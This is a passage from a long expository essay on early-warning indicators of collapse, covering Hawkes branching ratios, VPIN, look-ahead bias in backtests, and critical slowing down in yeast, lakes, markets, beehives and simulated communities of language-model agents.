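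The argument may be impossible to settle from market data alone. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) points out that an event triggered long after its cause leaves almost the same trace as an event from outside, so a limited record contains much less information about total n than about triggering over short periods. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, again found a ratio near 1, this time for eight heavily traded American shares. But the total depends on the assumed background rate, so Lee instead reports the amount of triggering within a fixed window. For windows of up to a second, that amount doesn't depend on the assumption. It would be a better quantity for a monitor to track than n, though Lee doesn't test whether it predicts crashes.

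Estimates near 1 could also hide danger. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulates a market that is mostly calm, with n at 0.65, except for an episode lasting eight memory times, when n jumps to 1.35 and activity grows exponentially. Assuming that n is constant typically gives an estimate of 0.96, although the true average over time is 0.79. This estimate overstates the risk during the calm period and understates it during the episode.

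Sornette's remedy is to let n vary over time and search the record for an episode when it exceeds 1. When the episode's timing and the memory time were both known, the test detected 88 per cent of episodes that lasted eight memory times, but only 19 per cent of those that lasted two. When both had to be estimated, it detected 65 per cent of the longer episodes. The false alarm rate depends heavily on the assumed memory time. In simulated surges made up only of outside events, the test wrongly reported self-excitation 4 per cent of the time when the assumed memory time was correct, and 34 per cent when it was twice the true value.

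All of these figures come from complete records, analysed afterwards. To see how the method would perform in real time, Sornette applied it to the 2015 outbreak of MERS, a respiratory disease, in South Korea. The method needed data up to 1 June, the day new cases peaked, to establish that patients who fell ill in late May were infecting more than one other person on average. Some delay is unavoidable because nobody can count an event's effects until they happen. The delay could be much shorter in a market where reactions take milliseconds, so the MERS result doesn't rule out a useful warning there. Sornette suggests reanalysing the near-critical estimates for financial markets, but the paper doesn't do so.

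The most direct follow-up on crashes is *Classification of flash crashes using the Hawkes(p,q) framework* by Wehrli and Sornette (2022). They tracked the branching ratio, n, around flash crashes in share and bond futures, currencies and cryptocurrencies, and found that the dynamics "are not universal". They describe short-term forecasting only as a potential use, and only for crashes that the market generates itself. A rise in n before one crash is therefore weak evidence that n will rise before the next.

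*Non-parametric Estimation of Quadratic Hawkes Processes for Order Book Events* (2020) suggests a possible reason. In data on European share-index and bond futures, recent trends and volatility made traders more likely to cancel orders, which reduces liquidity. The basic Hawkes process leaves this out because it ignores the size and direction of price changes. The same research group has proposed a model in which liquidity crises are occasional chance jumps between stable periods. If real crises happen this way, n might not rise gradually beforehand.

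One encouraging result comes from Gresnigt, Kole and Franses (2015), who modelled extreme returns on American shares, bonds and the dollar. On data they hadn't used to fit their models, they forecast crashes significantly better when the models allowed extreme moves in one market to trigger moves in another. This supports the idea that self-excitation carries information about the future. But they compared Hawkes models with other Hawkes models, and they weren't trying to predict flash crashes within a day.

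Nobody appears to have shown out of sample that the branching ratio gives useful lead time before flash crashes. The best evidence for it as a predictor is still the comparison of two afternoons in 2010.

The method might work better for AI agents than for markets, because an operator's logs can record which message prompted which action. In Sornette's simulations, having to infer what triggered what, together with the other unknowns, removed about half of the available information about n. An operator with good logs could count the actions each message prompted, without assuming a power law or an exponential.

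## Look-ahead bias and other ways a backtest exaggerates foresight

Almost all the evidence that VPIN or the branching ratio can warn of a crash comes from backtests, which test an indicator on past data. Anyone who runs a backtest already knows when the crash came, and that knowledge can affect the result in several ways. The best known is look-ahead bias, in which a backtest uses information that was not available at the time of the supposed prediction.

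### Later data in the calculation

Suppose an indicator reads 0.50 just before a crash, and 90 of the 100 earlier readings were lower. A trader at the time would have put it at the 90th percentile. If 300 calm readings follow, all below 0.50, an analyst who ranks the same reading against the whole record will put it at about the 97.5th percentile, making it look four times as rare as it did to the trader.

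VPIN's inventors included later data when they ranked their readings, but this made little difference. The later data slightly raised the threshold for the top 10 per cent, so an alarm based only on earlier readings would have sounded at the same time or a little sooner.

Two less obvious parts of the calculation also used later data. The inventors set the bucket size from the average daily volume over the whole sample. Bulk classification divides each minute's price change by σ, the standard deviation of such changes. According to Andersen and Bondarenko, σ is computed from the whole sample, so the labels for the morning of 6 May depended partly on later price changes.

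The crash itself can't have changed σ by much. Two and a half years of nearly round-the-clock trading contain roughly 900,000 minutes. Even if price changes in 30 of them were 20 times the usual size, σ would rise by less than 1 per cent.

A bigger problem is that an operator has to estimate σ from the past, which may have been much calmer than the present. Andersen and Bondarenko calculate that if volatility rises to five times σ, the share of minutes in which bulk classification assigns at least 95 per cent of the volume to one side goes from 10 to 74 per cent. An operator who had fixed σ in a calm year would therefore have seen VPIN jump at the start of a turbulent one and stay high. A backtest that estimates σ from both years hides much of this increase.

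The whole-sample σ affects everything VPIN's inventors calculated with bulk classification, including the 0.40 correlation between VPIN and the size of the next price change. It doesn't affect their first paper on the crash, which used the tick rule and so needed no σ.

Look-ahead bias also can't explain why that paper's claim of a record high before the crash was wrong, since Andersen and Bondarenko found higher readings on earlier days. Both teams agree that the record came on 6 May, but it came after the crash. A chart of daily highs would put the record on the day of the crash without showing that it came afterwards. Nobody has shown that the claim arose this way, but this mistake is easy to make with any indicator summarised by day.

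*Tracking toxicity in fast and complex markets* (2024) builds a measure from the same order imbalances as VPIN, but avoids look-ahead bias by updating the standard deviation bucket by bucket. It computes the imbalances for individual shares in the Dow Jones index and measures how closely they move together, without using long-outdated data. The measure tracked several flash crashes adequately but didn't anticipate them, so it is a coincident indicator. Because it also differs from VPIN in other ways, this doesn't prove that VPIN's apparent foresight came from look-ahead bias.

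### Designs chosen after the event

A backtest that uses only past data at every step can still mislead if the analyst chose its design after seeing the crash. An indicator that gives a warning at random on 5 per cent of days has a 5 per cent chance of having given one on the day of a given crash. With 14 unrelated indicators like this, the chance that at least one gave a warning that day is 51 per cent, and with 100 it is more than 99 per cent. Variants of a real indicator resemble one another, so the chance rises more slowly as more are tried.

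Andersen and Bondarenko apply this reasoning to VPIN. Its inventors developed it after the flash crash, and nobody would propose a crash indicator that had been low just before that crash. VPIN's high reading on 6 May is therefore weak evidence that it will be high before the next one.

They also call VPIN "a moving target". Its inventors switched from the tick rule to bulk classification, then replaced the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme price changes. In their rejoinder, the inventors then emphasised results based on blocks of equal volume instead of minutes. Each change may have been an improvement, but they made every one already knowing what a crash indicator ought to show on 6 May.

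The choice of settings can greatly change a backtest's results. The inventors' figure of 79 per cent for large price changes during periods of high VPIN came from their most favourable settings, while their standard settings gave 52 per cent. The most favourable settings used buckets five times as large, which gave prices more time to move, so some of the difference does not reflect better prediction. Wu and colleagues report that tuning raised the accuracy of VPIN's warnings from 80 to 93 per cent in the Lawrence Berkeley search over 16,000 designs.

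### Studying only the systems that failed

Researchers often begin testing an indicator on famous collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, compare this to a mistake made in a California criminal trial, *People v. Collins*. A mathematics instructor testified that a randomly chosen person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The prosecution had produced a match, and the lower courts convicted. But among 12 million innocent people, about one would match by chance, so the small chance that any particular innocent person would match doesn't mean that someone who matches is very unlikely to be innocent. The state's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968.

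A long historical record offers so many opportunities for rare events that some collapses will be due to chance alone. To see what such collapses look like, Boettiger and Hastings simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a certain size. They kept conditions constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 out of 1,000 still collapsed by chance.

Rising variance and rising autocorrelation, the usual signs of critical slowing down, were more common in the 500 observations before each of the 266 collapses than in records from otherwise identical populations. Anyone who had only the records of the collapses would have concluded that many of them had been foreseeable. A second model with different dynamics produced the same effect.

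The collapse of these populations does not show that the warnings were right. Boettiger and Hastings argue that, at the moment of the forecast, each population was still under a strong pull back towards its normal size and would probably have recovered. The signs seem to predict collapse only because the researcher has left out the populations that showed the same signs and recovered.

Cutting off the end of each record, where the run of bad luck that causes the collapse occurs, would remove the false signs. But to choose where to cut, a researcher would have to know the population's resting point, which moves when a real tipping point is approaching. Cutting early would also weaken genuine signals. And a forecaster can't choose the cut by counting back from the collapse, because no collapse has happened yet.

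Fitting a model of the expected transition worked better. Boettiger and Hastings used one to estimate how fast each population was approaching a fold, the type of tipping point at which a stable state disappears. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero, so there were no false alarms. The method succeeded because it tests for one specific pattern, whereas many things can make variance rise. Boettiger and Hastings caution that it can still be subject to the fallacy. It also requires the analyst to know what kind of tipping point to expect.

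Data from healthy periods are especially important because failures are rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of periods end in failure, and that a sign appears before 60 per cent of failures and in 30 per cent of healthy periods. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 end in failure, and the sign appears in 60 of them. It also appears in 2,970 of the 9,900 healthy periods. Failure therefore follows only 60 of the sign's 3,030 appearances, or about 2 per cent.

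The sign does carry information, since it doubles the risk from 1 to 2 per cent. But a study of failures alone would report only that the sign came before 60 per cent of them, and that figure is compatible with very different indicators:

| Share of healthy periods with the sign | False alarms in 10,000 periods | Share of signs followed by failure |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5,940 | 1% |
| 30% | 2,970 | 2% |
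| 5% | 495 | 11% |
| 1% | 99 | 38% |
| 0.6% | 59 | 50% |

In the first row, the sign has no predictive value because it is as common in healthy periods as before failures. In the last row, it is right half the time.

A backtest that includes healthy periods can still mislead if their proportion is unrealistic. A researcher who collects 100 failures and 100 healthy periods will see the sign 60 times in the first group and 30 times in the second, and may report that two out of three signs are followed by failure. In use, the figure would be one in fifty. The AUC is 0.65 in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the difference. The term "false positive rate" can also confuse readers, because this sign's rate is 30 per cent in the usual sense but 98 per cent by the Berkeley team's definition, which is the share of alarms that are false.

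In their reply to Andersen and Bondarenko, Wu and colleagues write that VPIN gave strong signals for "a number of stocks" more than an hour before the flash crash. They don't say how many other stocks it gave no signal for, or how often it gave one for the same stocks on ordinary days. Without those numbers, readers can't tell which row of the table VPIN belongs in.

### Language models that remember the outcome

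With language models, later information can get into a backtest even if the analyst handles the data perfectly, because the model may have learned it in training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that the training text often contains both the original news and later articles about how the market reacted. A model can learn that a company announced a loan and that its shares then rose sharply. When asked to forecast the share price from the announcement, it may recall the rise instead of predicting it.

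*Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tests how language models trade on fake news. One test used a tweet from 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. Wang and Saxena showed the tweet to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with recent share prices and a holding of 300 shares, and asked it to buy, sell or hold. They varied the price moves and holdings over 162 decisions, and Gemini sold in 28 per cent of them. Of the 116 replies in which it didn't sell, 98 named the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

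They then replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President" and left the rest of the tweet unchanged. Gemini now sold in 96 per cent of decisions.

A backtest with the original tweet would have suggested that Gemini is fairly good at resisting false reports. Wang and Saxena conclude that it appears to be recalling the event instead of judging the claim. Gemini may instead have rejected the tweet as out of date because Obama is no longer president. Either way, it would be using information from after 2013, so the test would exaggerate its judgement.

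Gemini's memory also seems to be patchy. When Wang and Saxena gave it the exact text of the fake Eli Lilly tweet from 2022, with the real company's shares to trade, it sold in 97 per cent of decisions, apparently without recognising the hoax. An analyst therefore can't correct for memory by assuming a model recognises every well-known event.

The error could be much larger for a population of agents than for a single agent. If hundreds of agents run on the same model, most of them may recognise an old hoax and not sell. The population would then look stable in a replay, even though a new hoax with similar wording could make nearly all of them sell.

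*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a measure called Lookahead Propensity. It assumes that a model will answer confidently about a date if it has memorised later coverage of it, and should abstain if it has never seen the date. The measure can identify suspect forecasts, but the analyst still has to find a model that hasn't memorised the later coverage.

In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, using only text from before each model's cutoff. They applied the same restriction to the examples that taught the models to follow instructions, because later facts could otherwise have leaked in at that stage. Tests of how well each model predicted text confirmed that its knowledge stopped at its cutoff year.

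These models could still forecast. Yan and colleagues used them to predict share returns from headlines covering 61,000 combinations of company and day, and obtained an annualised Sharpe ratio of 3.20. This ratio divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the variability of that excess return, and investors usually consider a value above 1 good. Hindsight therefore does not fully explain why language models do well in backtests, at least for ordinary share returns.

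However, each of these models has only 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models behind today's most capable agents. Researchers can use them to test whether a forecasting method works without hindsight, but not to learn how a population of modern agents would have behaved in an old crisis.

### Safeguards

*Real-time reconstruction* means recomputing an indicator for each past moment from only the data available then. It prevents look-ahead bias if the thresholds and scaling factors are also computed this way. Andersen and Bondarenko did something close to this when they judged VPIN's warning of the flash crash using only data from before the crash. In a longer sample, they also set the bucket size from recent volume instead of the whole-sample average.

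When a backtest uses a language model, the analyst also has to establish what the model's training data covered. It is safest to use events that happened after that data ends, but there may be very few. Changing names and dates takes less work, though other details may still identify the event. Operators of AI agents can make later tests much easier by keeping old thresholds and model versions along with their logs.

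*Held-out events* are failures that the analyst sets aside while designing an indicator and uses only to test the finished version. They keep the analyst from mistaking a good fit to an already studied crash for foresight. The analyst must hold out whole events, because randomly selected readings would not be independent of the rest. Two successive VPIN readings, for example, share 49 of their 50 buckets, so a random split would put near-copies in both the design data and the test data.

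A perfect score is weak evidence when a backtest contains few events. If an indicator catches the only crash, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its true hit rate is at least 5 per cent. If it catches five out of five, that lower bound rises to 55 per cent.

*Pre-registration* means publishing the indicator, its settings, the alarm threshold and the definition of failure before looking at the test data. It prevents researchers from trying many designs and reporting only the best one. Something similar happened by accident in the VPIN dispute. Andersen and Bondarenko had written down their explanation of how trading speed inflates VPIN before its inventors introduced bulk classification. They could therefore test it on a version of VPIN they had never seen, and it held up. This makes their explanation more convincing than if they had devised it after seeing both versions.

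*Benchmark predictors* show whether a new indicator adds information beyond what a simpler one already provides. A fair benchmark should cover the same time horizon as the indicator. Andersen and Bondarenko acknowledge that realised volatility is a more suitable benchmark for VPIN than the VIX, because VPIN responds to current price changes, while the VIX measures expected volatility over a month.

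A benchmark needs the same protection against look-ahead bias as the indicator. When Andersen and Bondarenko showed that realised volatility could predict above-average volatility almost without error, they calculated both the thresholds and the average from the whole sample, so a trader in early 2008 could not have known them. The comparison with the Berkeley study is still reasonable because that study also defined "average" from its whole record, but neither error rate measures how well the method would have done in real time.

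*Healthy controls* are records of comparable populations or periods in which nothing failed, and they prevent the prosecutor's fallacy. Showing that an alarm is reliable can take many of them. In the example above, half of all alarms are correct only if the false positive rate is about 0.6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is that low, a researcher would need about 500 independent healthy periods without a false alarm.

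An indicator that never raises an alarm would score well if it were tested only on controls, so a test needs to include failures as well. Wu and colleagues dealt with this problem by assigning a false positive rate of 100 per cent to any test that produced no alarms.

Historical records rarely contain enough comparable cases both with and without a collapse. Boettiger and Hastings point out that experiments with many replicates avoid the prosecutor's fallacy, because the researcher keeps every population, whether or not it collapses.

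## Critical slowing down tested in laboratories, markets and the field

Ecologists can avoid some of the problems of backtests by deliberately pushing living populations towards collapse. Two well-known experiments found the signs that the theory of critical slowing down predicts. Tests on market crashes, unmanipulated lakes and beehives have been much less successful.

### Yeast close to extinction

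Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew many populations of yeast in a sugar solution. Kardar (2013) explains why they used yeast in a commentary with the same title. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell lives partly on sugar that its neighbours have digested. A population therefore starves if it is too sparse.

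At the end of each growth cycle, the team moved a small fraction of the cells to fresh solution. The smaller the fraction, the more the population had to grow to make up the loss. With moderate fractions, a population could stay dense or die out, depending on how many cells it started with, but it always died out when the fraction was very small.

A later yeast experiment, *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, shows how narrow the margin between survival and extinction can be. Populations survived when the researchers transferred one cell in 1,400 each cycle and died out at one in 1,600. To keep its size, a population has to double about 10.5 times per cycle at the first dilution and 10.6 times at the second.

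As Dai and his colleagues pushed populations closer to the tipping point, fluctuations in population density became larger and lasted longer. Populations near the tipping point also collapsed after a dose of salt, while those in better conditions recovered. The experiment was well controlled because the team could compare many populations at each level of stress and had measured the tipping point directly.

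The study didn't measure lead time, however. The researchers compared populations at different levels of stress, so they learned how the signs change with distance from the tipping point. To estimate lead time, someone watching a single population would also have to know how fast the stress was increasing.

In his doctoral thesis, *Spatio-temporal dynamics before population collapse* (2014), Dai went on to study yeast populations that exchanged cells. Fluctuations still grew before a collapse, but less than in isolated populations, because the exchange evened out local differences. A population of AI agents that constantly influence one another may likewise show a weaker signal than the isolated cultures did.

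### A lake with added predators

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tried to push a whole lake ecosystem into a different state. Small fish dominated Peter Lake in Michigan and ate its zooplankton, the tiny animals that graze on algae. The lake already had about 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and another 30 in June and July 2009. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held almost 1,300 young ones.

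The effects spread down the food chain. Small fish hid, formed shoals and became scarcer, larger zooplankton took over, and algae levels swung up and down. By mid-August 2010 Peter Lake closely resembled neighbouring Paul Lake, which the team had left alone and bass had dominated throughout.

Carpenter and his colleagues looked for warnings in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, which are three steps down the food chain from the bass. They sampled the water every day in summer, and floating sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes. They computed each day's main indicators from only the previous 28 days, so this step had no look-ahead bias.

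In July 2009, the daily recovery rate in Peter Lake fell close to zero and lag-1 autocorrelation approached 1. Variance was also high for most of that summer. These signs appeared about 13 months before the lake finished changing.

That lead time overstates how early the warning came, because it is measured to the end of the change. The bass were already breeding in the summer of 2009, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the signs appeared "while a transition was underway". A warning at that stage could still be useful if there was time to reverse the change, but they didn't test whether removing the bass would have reversed it.

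Paul Lake had the same weather, so a heatwave or a storm can't easily explain the difference between the lakes. But Paul Lake was already in the state that Peter Lake was moving towards, so it doesn't show how a lake full of small fish behaves when nobody disturbs it. The best evidence on that comes from the three years before the experiment, when Peter Lake's chlorophyll varied less each year, relative to the average, than Paul Lake's. One lake of each kind is too few to estimate a false positive rate.

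The researchers describe their conditions as "ideal" for detecting warnings. They changed one lake more slowly than its plankton responded, and sampled both lakes often and in the same way. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

### Market crashes

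If market crashes are tipping points of the same kind, prices should also show slowing beforehand. Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016), in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical*, looked for this slowing in three American and two European share indices. They examined the Dow Jones before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008, and the other indices before the more recent of these crashes. For each crash, they took about four years of daily prices up to the index's peak, subtracted the smooth trend and computed the indicators over a moving window of 500 days.

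Autocorrelation showed little or no upward trend before any of the crashes. Variance rose strongly before all four Dow Jones crashes, and usually rose in the other indices too. The researchers conclude that the markets were not approaching a tipping point. They think the shocks gradually grew until one set off a crash. This would explain why variance rose and autocorrelation didn't, though other explanations might fit too.

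They also searched 115 years of Dow Jones data for very strong upward trends in variability. They found 16, of which nine came before a crisis and seven were false alarms. By their dates, the 16 signals lasted about 22 years in total, or roughly a fifth of the period. Six of the eight crises in their table began while a signal was on, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

That suggests that rising variability is informative, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers matched each signal to the nearest recorded crisis after finding the signal, which makes matches easier to find. Lead times also varied widely. One signal began eight weeks before the 1973 oil shock, while another began more than four years before the 2000 dot-com crash. An investor who sold when that second signal began would have missed years of rising prices.

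Guttal and colleagues also took a preliminary look at the 30 companies in the Dow Jones before the 2008 crash. Variance rose in most of the individual share prices too, so people could have seen this sign without an aggregate statistic. The correlation between most pairs of shares also rose, but detecting that required data on more than one company.

*Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) reports a similar test on four crises. The table shows the trend in each indicator over the 200 trading days before the crisis, measured by Kendall's τ, which is negative when the indicator falls. The TED spread is a gap between two interest rates that widens when lenders worry about banks.

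| Crisis | Data | Autocorrelation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng index | −0.29 | 0.78 |
| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Black Monday was the only crisis before which both indicators rose. If each trend had been equally likely to go up or down, we would expect one or two of the six rows to show two rises. Strong trends can also easily arise by chance here, because consecutive readings share 99 of their 100 days. After allowing for this overlap, Diks and his co-authors found statistical evidence of slowing before Black Monday and mixed or insignificant results for the later crises.

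The two teams disagree about some of the same events. Guttal and colleagues found no slowing in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash. Before 2008, they found rising variance in the index, while Diks and colleagues found falling variance. The teams used windows of different lengths and removed the trend differently, so whether a warning appears can depend on the analyst's settings. Both teams also ended their data at the market's peak, which nobody could have identified at the time.

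Tu, D'Odorico and Suweis (2020), in *Critical slowing down associated with critical transition and risk of collapse*, studied the cryptocurrency boom and bust of 2017 and 2018, and their results support Guttal's position. Standard deviation rose steadily, while autocorrelation stayed high throughout and gave no signal. Overall, the market evidence is moderate for rising variability and poor for slowing. None of these tests involves a crash that was over within minutes, like that of 6 May 2010.

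### Nine lakes that nobody manipulated

Most of the market tests began with known crashes. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) also tested records in which no tipping point occurred. Their paper, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used long-term plankton counts from nine lakes, including Windermere in England and Lake Kinneret in Israel.

The researchers first checked which sudden changes looked like tipping points. A change qualified only if the plankton jumped from one level to another over time and also jumped in response to a small change in temperature and nutrients. The researchers also looked for signs that the plankton could settle at either level under the same conditions. They examined algae and zooplankton separately, and only four of the 18 resulting cases qualified. In Lake Washington, the algae seemed to pass a tipping point while the zooplankton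 changed abruptly in some other way.

O'Brien and his colleagues acknowledge that these classifications are a "best guess", because observations alone can't prove the mechanism. But if the classifications are roughly right, most sudden changes in these lakes were of a kind that the theory doesn't necessarily predict.

The team then tested the indicators on 44 series that led up to a tipping point and 242 that did not. They prepared the data in whatever way gave the most correct warnings before real tipping points, so the results should overstate the indicators' accuracy. Even so, the traditional method, which follows one series through a moving window, had only a 29 per cent probability of being right in yearly data. The best method, which combined several kinds of plankton and used the whole record up to each date, scored 59 per cent in monthly data and 71 per cent in yearly data, but the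 uncertainty was too large to rule out 50 per cent. Always answering "no tipping point" would have been right for 85 per cent of the series.

EWSNet, a machine-learning model trained on simulated tipping points, did no better. In monthly data, one version raised an alarm for 92 per cent of the series that led to a tipping point, but also for 80 per cent of those that did not. At those rates, 44 series of the first kind and 242 of the second would produce about 40 correct warnings and 194 false ones. Only 17 per cent of the warnings would be correct, compared with 15 per cent if series were picked at random. Another version, which used rescaled data, raised alarms more often for healthy series than for failing ones.

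O'Brien and colleagues used the models and indicators without tailoring them to each lake. Tailoring might improve the results, but it requires knowledge of each system, which generic warning signs were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Ten beehives

In the honeybee study of November 2026, Proverbio and colleagues tested each step from theory to warning, starting with three mathematical models of a colony. In all three, the colony shrinks as more of its foraging bees die, and it disappears at a critical death rate. The models show critical slowing down as the death rate nears that point, but detecting it in simulations took years of data. A one-year record was too short even with ten readings a day.

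The team then examined records from ten real colonies in northern Italy. In 2018, researchers had treated five of them against *Varroa*, a parasitic mite, and left the other five, 4 kilometres away, untreated. Four of the untreated colonies died, and the other six colonies survived. From August to November, a sensor in the middle of each hive recorded the temperature every 20 minutes.

For each hive, Proverbio and his colleagues calculated how consistently each indicator had moved in the expected direction, using only data available at the time. They then used the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, to measure how well these trends separated the colonies that died from those that survived.

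| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not tested | 0.48 |

The theoretical indicators were useless here, and some did worse than chance. Falling mean temperature did slightly better in both data sets, plausibly because it reflects colony size. In the models, the colony shrinks steadily instead of staying large until a sudden collapse, so its size is itself a warning. Bees keep a healthy hive at about 35 °C in summer, which is harder for a weak colony.

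Ten hives are too few to establish that mean temperature predicts colony collapse. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.66 from four dead and six surviving colonies has a standard error of about 0.19, so the true value could easily be 0.5, which is no better than chance. Infestation and death also nearly coincided, so an indicator might be detecting mites, or some difference between the two sites, without predicting collapse.

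The alarm results are more discouraging than the AUC. The alarm threshold for mean temperature was the one that worked best on these same data, and the signal had to last at least five days. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm went off in all ten hives. With daily averages, it went off in all six surviving colonies but only two of the four that died. All the hives cooled towards winter, so a falling temperature was hardly specific to failing ones.

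Nobody could calculate a precise lead time, because people inspected the colonies only about once a month and the exact dates of death are unknown. Some warnings came several weeks before a hive's temperature changed suddenly, but healthy hives went through similar changes in October.

One problem is that temperature is a poor measure of a colony's strength. In several hives, the number of bees fell between August and October, but the temperature stayed stable because the remaining bees kept the hive warm. A company could have the same problem if it monitored the length of its AI agents' work queue but automatically added computing capacity whenever the queue grew. The queue would look normal until the company had no more capacity to add.

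Successive temperature disturbances were also strongly correlated even in healthy hives, whereas the simplest model of critical slowing down assumes they are independent. This left little room for autocorrelation to rise. Some of the sharpest changes in the indicators came when people handled the sensors at the end of September.

These results show that a beekeeper with a good thermometer and a season of data couldn't have used critical slowing down to decide which hives to save. They don't refute the theory, since the colonies may well have been slowing down.

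### Why success in experiments does not carry over

The yeast researchers increased a single stress and knew how close it was to the fatal level. In most real systems, several stresses change at once and nobody knows where the tipping point is. The warning signs rest on the assumption that a population's speed of recovery from small disturbances indicates how large a shock it can survive. Dai found that this assumption can fail when several stresses change together. A population of AI agents could easily face several changing stresses if its operator changed the underlying model, the tools and the workload in the same month.

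The experimenters also increased the stress slowly, as the theory requires. Carpenter and his colleagues added a few dozen bass to a lake over a year, while the plankton in it respond within days. Software updates, by contrast, often reach every agent within hours.

The experimenters could also measure the relevant quantities. Yeast density is what collapses, and algae responded strongly to the changes in Peter Lake's fish. For a market, it isn't clear which quantity should recover more slowly. Share prices are easy to record, but the weakening might occur in traders' willingness to buy, which is hard to observe until they are called on to buy.

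Finally, the yeast team had many copies of the same population, so they could measure how much the indicators vary by chance, which is impossible with a single Dow Jones index. The team also knew which populations were close to collapse. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of two bird species, points out that conservation managers have to judge populations whose fate is still unknown. They have no established rule for how large a change in an indicator means that collapse is near. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a review of the field by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), emphasises that even a correct warning doesn't tell them when the collapse will come.

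AI agents are easier to test than bees or markets because an operator can copy them. A company could run fifty copies of the same group of agents in a test environment, slowly increase the workload in half of them until they fail, and keep the other half at a normal load. It would know how much stress it had applied, could record every action, and could count false alarms among the healthy copies. The test would cover only the kinds of stress the company thought to try, so the deployed agents might still fail in another way.

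## Warning statistics computed from groups of language-model agents

Most of the evidence on groups of language-model agents comes from simulations, which researchers can repeat many times to see which runs fail. A warning signal from these runs is convincing only if researchers computed it from data recorded before the failure and also tested it on runs that did not fail, and few studies so far do both.

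### Autocorrelation in a simulated community

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for critical slowing down in a simulated community called CIVA. Their main experiments start with 25 residents, all controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each day the residents exchange messages and choose one of three factories to work in. They can also give each other resources or attack each other. A successful attacker kills the victim and takes everything the victim owns. Each resident starts with about eight units of resources and uses about one a day, so a resident who earns nothing survives for about a week.

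The residents need to cooperate because factories with few workers are inefficient. If 25 residents spread themselves evenly over the three factories, they produce about 17 units a day, too little to keep everyone alive. If they merge the factories into one, they produce almost 25.

The researchers changed the residents' values by adding a few sentences to their instructions. When they told every resident to disregard the well-being of others, the population quickly collapsed. When they told every resident to reject tradition, it grew briefly and then settled.

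To test for critical slowing down, they ran further simulations that started with between 3 and 33 residents, and gave the new instructions to about half of them. They first estimated the average daily change in population at each population size. This gave a stable size, to which the community tends to return, and a lower threshold, below which it tends to die out. The wider the gap between the two, the more residents a community can lose and still recover. They then computed the population's lag-1 autocorrelation with one-day steps.

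| Instructions to half the residents | Gap between stable size and threshold | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Implied recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject benevolence | 5.4 residents | 0.993 | 142 days |
| Reject power | 11.2 residents | 0.989 | 90 days |
| No change | 19.0 residents | 0.985 | 66 days |
| Reject tradition | 21.4 residents | 0.958 | 23 days |

The last column applies the simple model of slow recovery to these autocorrelations.

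The communities rank as the theory predicts, with the highest autocorrelation where the gap is narrowest. But both columns come from the same simulations, so they don't confirm each other independently. The recovery times are also suspiciously long for simulations that lasted only 50 or 100 days. Much of the autocorrelation probably comes from each community's slow growth or decline from its starting size, a trend the researchers don't mention removing. That trend is also a kind of recovery, but from a much larger disturbance than the everyday fluctuations a monitor would rely on.

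Zhang, Wang and colleagues computed the autocorrelation after the runs had finished and used only communities that had not collapsed. Their results don't show whether autocorrelation rises before a collapse, how early it rises, or how often it rises in healthy communities. The researchers compared sets of instructions, which helps identify the ones that make a community fragile. They call their use of these concepts an "empirical diagnostic framework" and warn that the thresholds for collapse depend on the underlying model.

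This would be hard to turn into an alarm for a single community. With 50 days of data, an autocorrelation of 0.985 has a standard error of about 0.024 by the standard approximation. That is three times the difference in autocorrelation between the unchanged community and the most fragile one. Reliably telling those two apart would take roughly 2,700 days of data from each.

The number of residents is the obvious benchmark predictor, because a community close to its lower threshold is in danger whatever its autocorrelation. A forecasting test would be fairly easy, since the team ran 312 simulations and some of them collapsed. They could compute the number of residents and the autocorrelation from the first 20 days of each run and see which better predicts what happens later.

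### How early the danger builds up

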